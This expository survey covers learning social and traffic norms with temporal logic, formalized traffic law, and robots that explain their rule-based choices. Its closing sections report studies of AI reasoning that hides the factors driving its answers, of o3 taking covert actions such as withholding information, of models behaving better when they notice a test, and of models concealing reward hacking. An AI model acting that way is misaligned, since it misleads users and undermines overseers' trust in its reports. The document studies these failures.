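A heavy cart rolls towards five customers, and a clerk pushes it into a side aisle, where it hits a man and stops. In one shop the aisle is long and straight, and the cart would have stopped by itself if nobody had been there. In another, the aisle loops back to the five customers, and the cart would have reached them if it had not hit the man. Both visits have the trace {*danger*}, {*push*}, {*injury*}. Some moral rules distinguish the two visits, because the man's injury is the means of saving the others in the looping shop and a side effect in the straight one.

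The rule depends on whether the rescue would have worked without the man, and no single trace contains that information. A learner with a model of the environment, such as an MDP, can work it out by removing him from the model and predicting what the cart does. A proposition for the shape of the aisle would separate these two traces, but it would not help in cases with different details.

Even a perfect model of the shop leaves out the clerk's intention. If a clerk in the looping shop thinks the aisle is straight, she does not mean to use the man to stop the cart. A shopper who pushes her cart into someone's heel may be clumsy or spiteful. Arnold and colleagues argue that people use intentions to decide which consequences to hold an agent responsible for. In their example, someone opens a fire hydrant to put out a fire and save a house, but this also affects the street, the neighborhood's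 children and the water supply. They also point out that people often explain a risky act by describing when they would not have done it.

Deontic logics of agency address part of this with an operator read as "the agent sees to it that" (STIT). In its basic form, an agent sees to it that p if her choice guarantees p whatever everyone else does. The operator distinguishes what somebody brought about from what merely happened. But both clerks guaranteed the man's injury, so the operator does not separate a means from a side effect. It also does not identify the spiteful shopper if she might have missed, since her choice guaranteed nothing. The same problem arose for good conduct in SlimChance, where the demonstrator tried at every step and almost never succeeded.

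Scheutz and Little mention richer logics with operators for control and attempt, and one with operators for knowledge and belief, in which an agent's duties can depend on what it believes. Work on such logics continues, for instance in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025). Scheutz and Little note that none of the logics they survey comes with a method for learning norms.

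A learner can still get some evidence of intention by observing the same person more than once. Suppose a clumsy shopper hits whoever is in front of her 2% of the time, while a spiteful one hits a neighbor she dislikes 50% of the time. If a shopper hits that neighbor both times they meet, the evidence favors spite by 625 to 1. A similar comparison could show whether the clerk was relying on the man in the aisle. If she knew about the loop and wanted only to save the five, she would push the cart into the aisle when somebody was standing there but not when it was empty. Runaway carts are too rare for that comparison, so a learner would have to ask her what she would have done.

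## Learning driving and walking conventions from human data

The supermarket example is invented, but researchers have recorded thousands of real drivers on public roads. Traffic law is also written down, so one can compare the conventions a learner finds with the legal rules. Most of these conventions concern distances, speeds and times, so STL suits them.

### Finding the number in a rule

Most drivers would agree that nobody should follow the car in front too closely, but few could say how close is too close. A learner can get a number from recordings if a designer supplies the form of the rule:

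G (*gap* ≥ c)

Here *gap* is the time gap, the distance to the car in front divided by the follower's speed, and c is an unknown constant. Formulas with such constants are called parametric STL. The learner picks the tightest value, the largest c for which every recording satisfies the rule. Smaller values also fit the recordings but forbid less, and c = 0 forbids nothing.

Suppose the smallest gaps of three recorded drivers are 1.4, 0.9 and 1.1 seconds. The robustness score of each recording is its smallest gap minus c. The largest c that leaves no score below zero is therefore

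c = min(1.4, 0.9, 1.1) = 0.9

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), this rule requires a distance of 27 metres. If a fourth driver comes within 0.3 seconds of the car in front, c drops to 0.3 and the rule allows 9 metres, however carefully the other three drove. New recordings can lower c but never raise it, so after enough of them the rule describes the driver who follows most closely.

The method also returns a number even when there is no norm. Fitted to the distance between cars and roadside trees, it would produce a minimum distance from trees. A template with two blanks may have no single tightest rule. For example, with G(*speed* ≥ v → *gap* ≥ c), suppose the driver with the 0.9-second gap never exceeded 15 m/s, while the drivers with gaps of 1.1 and 1.4 seconds drove at 30 m/s. A rule requiring 0.9 seconds at every speed fits all three drivers, and so does a rule requiring 1.1 seconds from 20 m/s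 upwards. Neither is tighter, because each forbids something the other allows.

### Keeping the tailgater from setting the rule

A probabilistic fit lets some recordings break the rule. A simple version raises c but charges a price λ for every second by which a driver falls short of it. It maximizes

c − λ · Σᵢ max(0, c − gapᵢ)

With λ = 0.6, raising c from 0.3 to 0.9 gains 0.6 and adds a penalty of 0.36, because only the tailgater falls short. Above 0.9 two drivers fall short, so each further tenth of a second gains 0.1 and adds a penalty of 0.12. The learner therefore stops at 0.9, the value it had before the tailgater arrived. With λ = 0.4 it goes on to 1.1 and counts the driver at 0.9 as a violator too. The value of λ determines how many drivers may break the rule, and the right value can't be determined from the recordings. The Bayesian comparison of rules with and without an exception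 likewise depended on an assumed error rate.

Labels remove part of this guesswork. If someone labels the recording at 0.3 seconds as bad and the other three as good, any c above 0.3 and up to 0.9 separates them. A learner that looks for the widest margin chooses 0.6, which gives the good driver with the smallest gap a score of 0.3 and the bad driver −0.3. But the rule then permits a gap of 0.7 seconds, even though no one has labeled any gap between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds.

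An instruction can replace many labels. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) gives an example in which two recorded paths both bring a robot to a lamp, but only one keeps away from the wall. A person could say in one sentence whether avoiding the wall matters.

### Asking people which drive they prefer

People can also compare two drives without naming a number or condemning either. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, learn from such comparisons while keeping traffic rules as a hard limit. They start from an STL formula for the rules and attach a positive weight to each of its parts. For two requirements joined by "and", with margins m₁ and m₂, the score is

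min(w₁ · m₁, w₂ · m₂)

Suppose a car must stay clear of a crosswalk and below a speed limit. A drive's score is the smaller of its two margins after each is multiplied by a weight. Drive A has 2 metres and 6 km/h to spare, and drive B has 4 metres and 3 km/h. With both weights at 1, A scores 2 and B scores 3. A passenger prefers the slower drive A, so the learner looks for weights that rank A higher. With w₁ = 1 for distance and w₂ = 0.4 for speed, A scores min(2, 2.4) = 2 and B scores min(4, 1.2) = 1.2. Lowering a weight makes its requirement matter more, because a smaller margin is more likely to determine the score.

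A drive that exceeds the limit has a negative margin, which stays negative under any positive weight. Every unlawful drive therefore scores below every drive with a positive margin, whatever the passenger has chosen. A requirement to stop completely needs special treatment because even a perfect stop has no margin and scores 0. Karagulle and colleagues replace it with a switch that scores +∞ for a full stop and −∞ otherwise, so the ranking of lawful stops depends on the other requirements.

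They tested this with eight people aged 25 to 35 and two simulated scenes, a stop sign and a pedestrian on a crosswalk. For each scene, every participant saw 50 pairs of drives and chose one from each pair. The learner tried 1,000 random sets of weights on 35 of the pairs, kept the best set, and was tested on the other 15. It predicted 77.0% of the held-out choices at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crosswalk. Two standard preference learners predicted 75.7% and 76.7% at the stop sign, and 88.4% and 88.7% at the crosswalk. With so few participants, these differences are too small to rank the methods. All the methods were less accurate for participants who changed their answers when they saw the stop-sign questions again.

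The methods differed much more when one drive in each pair broke the law. This test covered only one participant and the stop sign. After training on lawful drives only, the two standard learners preferred the lawful drive in 40% and 31% of 100 pairs, which is worse than chance. Adding 50 pairs with an unlawful drive to the training data raised these rates to 87% and 100%. The weighted formula chose the lawful drive every time because the rule is built into it. A learner without a built-in rule may therefore fail to reject bad conduct if it has been trained only on good conduct.

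Participants compared only lawful drives, so the study does not measure how often people prefer an unlawful one. Karagulle and colleagues note that drivers sometimes prefer a rolling stop, in which the car slows but never quite halts. Their learner cannot reproduce that preference and would fit as many of the other choices as possible. It also learns preferences rather than norms.

The random search is not guaranteed to find the best weights. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* replaces it with an exact optimization, and its tests include real Formula 1 data. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (2026) continues the work on weighted temporal logic formulas.

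### Rules that grade the recordings

A person can also write the STL rules first and use them to judge the demonstrations. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) does this for grid worlds and simple simulated control problems, none of which involves social norms. Hard requirements, such as staying inside a robot's workspace, must hold throughout, while soft requirements concern things like efficiency. Each rule's weight is the total number of rules minus the number that take priority over it, so two hard rules and one soft rule that depends on both get weights of 3, 3 and 1 before rescaling. A demonstration's weighted robustness scores determine its reward.

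A good demonstration adds a reward to the states along its path. A bad one, which breaks a hard requirement, adds a penalty only to the states where the breach happened. Under a hand-written rule G(*gap* ≥ 0.5), a robot would learn from the tailgater's recording to avoid the states where the tailgating occurred, and would ignore the rest of the drive. This makes bad recordings useful instead of harmful, but a person has to supply the threshold that the time-gap learner was meant to find.

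*Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023), by the same researchers, applies this idea to simulated robot arms, again without social norms. Trained programs, not people, produced five demonstrations for each task. Only three of the door-opening demonstrations and four of the cube-placing ones succeeded, but the resulting robots opened the door in all 100 tests and placed the cube in 96 of 100. Puranic and colleagues list 16 to 100 demonstrations for competing methods. The hand-written rules already contain much of what those methods have to learn, so the result does not mean that five demonstrations could reveal an unknown convention.

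When the target was on the table, the arm pushed or dragged the cube there instead of lifting it. Its rules specified only where the cube should end up and how fast. Puranic and colleagues regard the new behavior as acceptable, but it would violate a norm if the table's owner didn't want it scratched.

### Walking near a robot

The distance that people keep from a robot can depend on who gives way. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) describes recordings of four people whose path a robot crossed. The robot slowed down and yielded in one condition and ignored them in the other, and the participants always knew which to expect. The researchers used maximum entropy IRL to recover a reward function for each condition. In one test, the model's predictions began to match the person's movements after two seconds. In this scenario,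 the model also outperformed a social force model, which treats people roughly like particles that repel one another.

This method produces a reward but no readable rule. An STL template such as G(*distance* ≥ c) would be readable, but if it were fitted to both conditions together, c would be the smaller of the two distances. If people pass 0.8 metres in front of a robot that yields and 1.5 metres behind one that doesn't, the fitted rule allows 0.8 metres in both cases. To distinguish the cases, the designer has to write who has priority into the template. Four people are also too few to establish a value of c for anyone else.

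Recordings of people also omit whatever people never have to think about. *Socially Acceptable Bipedal Navigation* (2023) presents a path planner for Digit, a two-legged robot, that learns social behavior from recordings of human crowds. Those recordings do not explicitly show the behavior that keeps the robot itself safe, so the researchers wrote it in STL by hand, drawing on a simplified model of the robot and on experience with the machine, and penalized violations during training.

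### Traffic law as formulas

Legal and technical experts can write driving rules down without any learning. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, work in four steps. They extract rules from German law, an international convention and court decisions, then restate each one precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers can check it. After that they define the terms it uses, such as "in the same lane", and combine them into a formula. They use metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators of LTL. The rule about following distance is, in simplified form,

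G((*following* ∧ ¬*recentCutIn*) → *safeDistance*)

where *recentCutIn* means that the car in front moved into the lane within the last three seconds. This exception could have rescued the time-gap learner. If the fourth driver's gap shrank to 0.3 seconds because a van cut in, and it grew again within three seconds, a template with the same exception would ignore the moment and return 0.9.

The safe distance itself depends on both cars' speeds. It is the follower's braking distance, minus that of the car in front, plus the distance the follower covers before reacting:

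d = v²/(2a) − v₁²/(2a₁) + v · t

Here v and a are the follower's speed and strongest braking, v₁ and a₁ are the same for the car in front, and t is the reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues set a = 10 m/s², a₁ = 10.5 m/s² and t = 0.3 seconds, which suits an autonomous car. The last column below shows the effect of a one-second reaction time.

| Follower's speed | Speed of the car in front | Safe distance, t = 0.3 s | Safe distance, t = 1 s |
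|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 11.1 m (a gap of 0.37 s) | 32.1 m (1.07 s) |
| 35 m/s | 30 m/s | 28.9 m (0.83 s) | 53.4 m (1.53 s) |
| 35 m/s | 25 m/s | 42.0 m (1.20 s) | 66.5 m (1.90 s) |

No constant time gap can reproduce this rule. The learned value of 0.9 seconds is more than twice what the formula requires when both cars drive at 30 m/s, and it is too short when the follower is 10 m/s faster.

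Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translate similar German rules into LTL in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. They split each rule into a premise and a conclusion and add the negated legal exceptions to the premise. For instance, the ban on passing on the right does not apply in dense traffic or on an acceleration lane. They also check the formulas against recorded drives, reasoning that a rule nearly everyone breaks probably contains a mistake.

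The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists TR2MTL, a system that uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. Such a system starts from the text of the law rather than from observed driving.

### How often drivers break the law

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German highways that follow each vehicle for several seconds. A vehicle counts as breaching a rule if it violates the rule at any moment.

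| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits, including the lower one for trucks | 77.9% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.9% |
| Do not drive faster than the traffic on the left | 99.2% |
| Do not impede the flow by driving slowly | 99.8% |
| Do not stop, turn round or reverse, and leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of these together | 36.6% |

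The shares of vehicles that broke each rule add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one, so fewer than 2% broke two or more. The low figure in the last row therefore comes from many drivers who mostly broke one rule each, rather than from a few who ignored them all. Tailgating and speeding rarely coincided, perhaps because a car close behind another can't go much faster than the car ahead.

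The perfect scores mean little because the recordings contain no situation that called for an emergency lane, so every vehicle satisfied the formula trivially. A learner with only these recordings would never find the rule, even though an ambulance may depend on it.

The 62.9% probably overstates how many vehicles keep a safe distance, because it assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Esterle and colleagues assumed one second and found that drivers followed too closely about 8% of the time at a German merge and 4% at a Chinese one. These figures look lower only because they measure time rather than vehicles. If 37 vehicles in 100 each came too close for a fifth of their recording, they would be too close for about 7% of the total time. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules*, which encodes another model of safe driving in STL, reports that violations were not frequent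 for its chosen traffic data, vehicle parameters and response times.

The choice of denominator matters even more for rules that apply only occasionally. Esterle and colleagues found that unsafe lane changes took up very little of the total recorded time, but about one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. A learner that counts moments when a rule does not apply will greatly overestimate how well people follow it.

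### When practice and the written rule differ

If a learner set its safe distance so that 5% of these vehicles broke the rule, it would count most of the 37% that broke the legal rule as compliant. But frequent breaches don't show that drivers reject the legal rule, since someone who tailgates may still object to being tailgated. Honking is better evidence than following distance of what drivers demand of one another. If drivers regularly honk at a car that stops completely at an empty junction, they don't demand a full stop there, even if the law requires one.

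Even then, a car has good reason to halt, because the rule protects people who aren't in the queue behind the car, such as a cyclist nobody has noticed. The honking drivers can't waive the rule for the cyclist. Karagulle and colleagues' design fits this case because it uses preferences only to choose among lawful stops. A rulebook that ranks the law above local custom could get the same result.

The car still needs to know the custom, because the driver behind may expect it to roll through. Gressenbuch and Althoff, in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, train neural networks to predict when other drivers will break a rule, using recordings of 110,000 vehicles on German highways. The inputs include the robustness scores of the rule and its parts, which show when a driver is getting closer to a breach. Breaches are much rarer than lawful driving in the data, so Gressenbuch and Althoff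 discard lawful examples until breaches make up 40% of the training set. Predicting breaches directly often worked better than predicting a vehicle's path and then checking it against the rules. The car can use what drivers do in practice to anticipate others while still following the law itself.

Observed driving is a better basis for a rule where the law is not specific. German law lets drivers ignore the duty to keep right if traffic is dense enough, but Esterle and colleagues found no density figure that a car could use, so they defined dense traffic as at least eight vehicles within 20 metres. For overtaking, the law requires a "substantially higher" speed, and they borrowed a figure of 10 km/h from a court ruling about trucks. Recordings of drivers could help to supply such numbers. For example, the density at which most drivers stop returning to the right-hand lane is a reasonable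 reading of "dense". This argument does not apply to braking distance, which physics determines.

Recordings can also help where written rules contradict each other. Traffic on a German motorway has the right of way over traffic that joins it. But where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must each let one vehicle in, which is called the zipper rule. Esterle and colleagues point out that the law does not make this rule an exception to the right of way. In their German recordings, only about 1% of vehicles broke the zipper rule, so drivers seem to agree on which rule applies. Courts do not allow a merging driver to force her way in, and they often divide the blame after a collision. A cautious car can satisfy both rules by letting others in when it has the right of way and waiting for a space when it doesn't.

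Drivers sometimes follow stricter norms than the law requires. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that autonomous cars can obey the rules without disturbing traffic because they react faster than people. By their formula, such a car may follow 11.1 metres behind another at 108 km/h. The three careful drivers in the time-gap example never came closer than 0.9 seconds, which is 27 metres at that speed. The driver in front cannot tell from her mirror how fast the car behind her reacts, so an autonomous car should keep the distance she would expect from a human driver.

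## Whether written rules help an agent justify and correct its conduct

Arnold and colleagues argue that an agent with explicit norms can justify itself when someone blames it, and that people can correct it more easily than one trained by inverse reinforcement learning. If a robot comes back from the supermarket with rice but no coffee and its owner asks why, this argument makes three claims: that the robot can give a reason its owner understands, that the reason actually determined its behavior, and that the owner can use it to change what the robot does next time. Each can be true without the others. For example, the robot could print its real reason as a formula that nobody can read, or give a clear and sensible reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

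### Answering "why" with the best alternative

Researchers at Tufts University built a robot shopper that answers such questions. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) describes how the robot finds its answers, and *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes how it puts them into English. The robot can afford either a pair of glasses or a watch, but not both. The same method works for groceries.

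Suppose the owner wants rice and coffee, and the robot has enough money for only one of them. It has two rules, which apply to each item separately:

- G ¬(*leave* ∧ *holding* ∧ ¬*paid*): never leave while holding an item that it has not paid for.
- F(*leave* ∧ *holding*): leave while holding the item.

The rule against stealing has the higher priority, so no number of missing items can justify a theft.

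| Behavior | Stolen items | Missing items |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the rice | 0 | 1 |
| Buys the coffee | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buys the rice and steals the coffee | 1 | 0 |
| Steals both | 2 | 0 |

The first two behaviors are equally good, and the robot happens to buy the rice. When the owner asks why some fact ψ is true, the program goes through three steps:

1. It checks whether ψ is true of what the robot did. If not, it answers that the question rests on a false premise.
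2. It looks for any possible behavior that would make ψ false. If there is none, it answers that anything else was impossible.
3. Otherwise it adds ¬ψ to the robot's rules with a priority above all the others, and plans again. This produces the best behavior in which ψ is false, and the program compares its violations with those of the actual behavior.

| Question | Best alternative | Answer |
|---|---|---|
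| Why didn't you buy anything? | None needed | It did buy the rice |
| Why didn't you buy both? | None exists | Buying both was impossible |
| Why did you buy the rice? | Buy the coffee | It could have done otherwise without breaking a more important rule |
| Why didn't you come out with both? | Buy the rice and steal the coffee | That would have broken a more important rule |

The owner can then ask what the robot would have done instead, which rules that would have broken, and why it would have been worse. Because the program compares the robot's behavior with the best alternative, the robot cannot justify its behavior by comparing it with a needlessly bad one. In the last row, the alternative involves one theft, although stealing both items would also have brought everything home.

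The answers reflect the robot's real reasons almost by design, because the same rules, priorities and planner produce both the behavior and the explanation. But the program works out the alternative, such as stealing the coffee, only after the owner asks, so an answer doesn't mean that the robot considered stealing while it was in the shop. Some answers are also incomplete. "It was impossible" leaves out the lack of money, which the owner needs to know. Kasenberg and colleagues note that their program does not look for what makes an alternative impossible.

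The program can also find the smallest set of facts that proves a violation. Three facts about a single moment prove a theft: the robot has left, is holding the coffee, and has not paid. Proving that the robot failed to bring coffee takes a fact about every step of the trip. The program stores this evidence, but the robot's replies do not yet use it.

The method has several limits:

- It needs a world without chance. If a crowd might push the robot through the door with unpaid rice, there is no single alternative to compare with, and Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how a robot should explain bad luck.
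- It can put only simple rules into English, those that apply "always" or "eventually" to a combination of facts about one moment. The consent rule for the care robot uses "until", so it falls outside this group.
- The 2020 planner counts a rule as either kept or broken and does not use the group's earlier violation cost, so a robot that blocked the exit cannot defend itself by saying that it moved on quickly.

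### How readers rated the answers

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the 2019 system on 89 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read five short dialogues between a human and the robot, in one of three versions. One version used the system's own answers. In a "vague" version, the robot said only, for example, that the alternative would have broken more important rules, without naming the rules or describing the alternative. A "literal" version had the full content but translated the formulas symbol by symbol, producing phrases like "always not leave the store". After each dialogue, participants rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale.

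| Statement | Variation in ratings explained by the version | System against vague version | System against literal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand what the robot is trying to communicate | 25% | Better (p < 0.001) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| I understand how the robot makes decisions | 28% | Better (p = 0.001) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| I trust the robot to obey norms in a principled way | 12% | Not significant (p = 0.06) | Better (p = 0.004) |

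Kasenberg and colleagues report these tests but no average ratings, so readers cannot tell how far apart the versions were on the five-point scale. They conclude that their system beat both alternatives on trust, but the 0.06 result does not support that conclusion.

The study shows that people find a fluent, specific answer clearer than a vague or clumsy one. It does not show that they understood the robot, because they rated their own understanding and never had to predict its next action. In 2020 the group itself cautioned that the study is not evidence that the explanation algorithm is useful, because all three versions used the same algorithm and differed mainly in wording. The study also had no comparison group that questioned a robot without written rules.

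### Justifying conduct by learned rules

The researchers wrote the shopping robot's rules themselves. In slides for the 2020 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues describe a long-term goal of building agents that learn objectives from language and behavior, act on them even when they conflict, and explain their actions in terms of those objectives. If the robot learns its rules instead, its answers will be true to those rules, even if people don't follow them.

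Scheutz and Little's learner, for example, concluded that shoppers have a duty to put something in their baskets. A robot with that rule might bring home a tin of soup that nobody wanted. If its owner asked why, it would answer that leaving with an empty basket would have broken a rule. That is a bad reason for buying soup, but because it is the robot's real reason, the answer helps the owner find the false rule and delete it.

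A missing rule is harder to notice. Suppose the learner never inferred that people must pay, and the robot steals both items. Its account of the trip doesn't mention payment. If the owner asks why it didn't pay, it answers that it could have paid without breaking a more important rule. She can work out from this that the robot has no rule about paying, but only if she thinks to ask. Learned priorities can also mislead her, because the robot will call one rule more important than another based on whatever weights it inferred.

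### Changing the rules in conversation

In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), users can add and remove the agent's norms in ordinary language. They can also ask what the agent would do under different norms without changing the ones it has.

Suppose the owner asks what would happen without the rule against stealing. Only missing items would count, so buying the rice and stealing the coffee would be as good as stealing both. If the robot also prefers shorter trips, it would steal both, because paying takes an extra step. The owner can see this and keep the rule. If she dislikes incomplete orders, she might add a rule that the robot must leave with everything or nothing, ranked just below the rule against stealing. The robot would then come home with nothing, which she may not have expected. She can find this out before the next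 shopping trip by asking another hypothetical question.

The 89 participants only read finished dialogues, so the study did not test whether people can improve an agent this way. To do that, people would need to foresee what a rule allows, and they are bad at this when the rule is a temporal formula. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people saw STL formulas that restricted how a team could move in a simple game of capture the flag, and judged whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win. They were right 45% of the time and tended to approve formulas that allowed the team to lose. Translating the formulas into indented English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference.

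Participants were also almost as confident when wrong as when right. This is a reason to be careful with the Tufts ratings, where people judged their own understanding. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people outside the research team.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether practice helps people answer questions about temporal logic formulas more accurately. Some of the 55 participants had to construct example plans before answering, and some of these also got automatic feedback on whether their plans satisfied the formula. Neither kind of practice made a significant difference. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

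The formulas in these two studies had between 17 and 97 symbols, so a single norm such as G ¬*block* should be much easier to read. But a robot's behavior depends on all its norms together, and a dozen short norms combine into a formula about that long. According to Siu and colleagues, *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), an earlier study of students and researchers, found that people made many errors translating English into LTL and fewer translating LTL into English. So an owner should probably state her rules in English and check them against examples of what the robot would do. Roy and Huang's learner already queries its teacher about examples.

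### Whether a language model's stated reason is the real one

A language model can explain itself in fluent English about any norm, including those the Tufts system can't translate, but its explanation may not be true. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts this reasoning as faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the reasoning, without bypassing it. Unfaithful reasoning can include factors that played no part in the decision or omit factors that did. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns models against both in its instructions.

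Omissions are the easier failure to test. The experimenter asks a question, then asks it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the user favors a certain answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint changed its decision, and honest reasoning would mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the worst model's reasoning mentioned it 39.7% of the time and the best model's 89.9%. The average was 53.9% for hints that relied on a model's tendency to agree with the user. An earlier study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

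A model at a supermarket service desk might refuse a refund because a note in its prompt suggests that the manager dislikes the customer. If its reasoning mentions only the missing receipt, the customer will go home to look for a receipt that would not have helped.

The customer may not see the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that keywords showing awareness of the hint appeared in 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. Searching for keywords is a crude measure. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But a difference of 59 points is too large to come from the choice of classifier alone, so the explanation a user reads is much less complete than the model's reasoning.

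These results don't show that stated reasons are always unreliable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. A model can use a planted hint without any reasoning, so the tests concentrate on cases where omissions are most likely. Many everyday norm judgments are probably similar, because a model can decide whether to join a queue with little written reasoning. But Young's questions came from academic exams, so the results may not carry over to norms.

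*Position* (2026) describes a test closer to the Tufts method. It changes the factors presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the model's behavior changes as that reasoning implies. If the service desk refused the refund because there was no receipt, it should grant the refund when the customer produces one. The Tufts program can calculate what its robot would have done, but a language model has to be run again with the changed prompt. The test covers only the factors given in the model's reasoning. To discover that the manager's dislike mattered, someone would have to suspect it and remove the note.

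Young describes a method that combines a language model with a separate program. The model translates a question into code or logical statements, and the program computes the answer. An agent could handle norms the same way, with the language model proposing a formula and a planner acting on it. The formula would then be the real reason for the behavior, although the model's reason for choosing it would remain uncertain. Young points out that the method does not work for open-ended questions, which cannot feasibly be translated this way.

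### Training on written rules

Developers also write down how their models should behave and train the models on the text. In OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, the model learns the wording of the safety rules and practices reasoning about them before it answers. OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research reported in 2025 that such training reduced how often the o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. The models sometimes recognized that they were being tested, which by itself made them behave better, so the rules may account for only part of the improvement.

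A lower rate of violations also doesn't show that the rule in a model's reasoning prevented violations. A model could have learned to avoid covert actions and, separately, to cite the rule. Changing the rule and checking whether the behavior changes with it would help distinguish these explanations.

Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, but mostly explains the reasons for the conduct it wants and relies on the model's judgment. Anthropic grants that fixed rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but objects that rules fail to anticipate every situation and that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it something broader. For instance, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that does not serve the person, might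 learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

Arnold and Scheutz raised the first objection, about the spirit of a norm. The second applies only to training. Adding a formula to the Tufts robot's list cannot change the robot's character, because the planner uses only the formula. A drawback of relying on judgment is that nobody can check it mechanically. A program can compare G ¬*block* with a recording, but a person or another model has to decide whether an agent followed "use good judgment in doorways."

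### Editing a rule and retraining a model

Changing a formula takes a moment, but the robot then has to plan again, which is quick only in small domains because each added norm enlarges the product MDP. With 500 shop states and ten two-state automata, the product can reach 512,000 states. Each "why" question can double that number, because the program adds the question to the rules before it plans. On a poster for the 2020 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues call the planner impractical for nontrivial domains.

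Changing the rules can have side effects, as when the rule about unfinished orders left the owner with no groceries. But the planner can predict these effects to the extent that its model of the shop is accurate.

People who correct a learned reward have no such preview, and their corrections can introduce errors. In the user study of *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), 12 participants gave a robot new demonstrations. In one condition, the robot first told them which feature it did not understand. When participants concentrated on that feature, they were less careful about others, such as those involving a person, the table and the coffee. Variation in these other features grew by factors of about 1.1 to 2.1. A learner that treats the new demonstrations as accurate in every feature might fix one fault and weaken something it had already learned correctly.

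Retraining a language model takes far more resources than either, and it can damage the explanations as well as the behavior. Young cites a finding that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit flaws in their reward, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. But retraining can also usefully extend a correction beyond its examples. The 50 explained answers that DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues used for training improved decisions in scenarios the examples did not cover, whereas a formula about flour prices would have changed only decisions about flour. Putting the rule in the prompt takes fewer resources than retraining, and models comply more often when it is there, but they can still ignore it.

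Nobody appears to have compared these methods on the same fault. A researcher could build three versions of a robot that steals coffee, one with a list of formulas, one with a learned reward and one run by a language model. A different group of people would question each robot and try to correct it by editing its rules, giving demonstrations or writing instructions. The comparison would have to measure whether the thefts stop, how long that takes and what else changes, since a correction that stops the stealing may also stop the robot from buying rice, and its owner may not notice.
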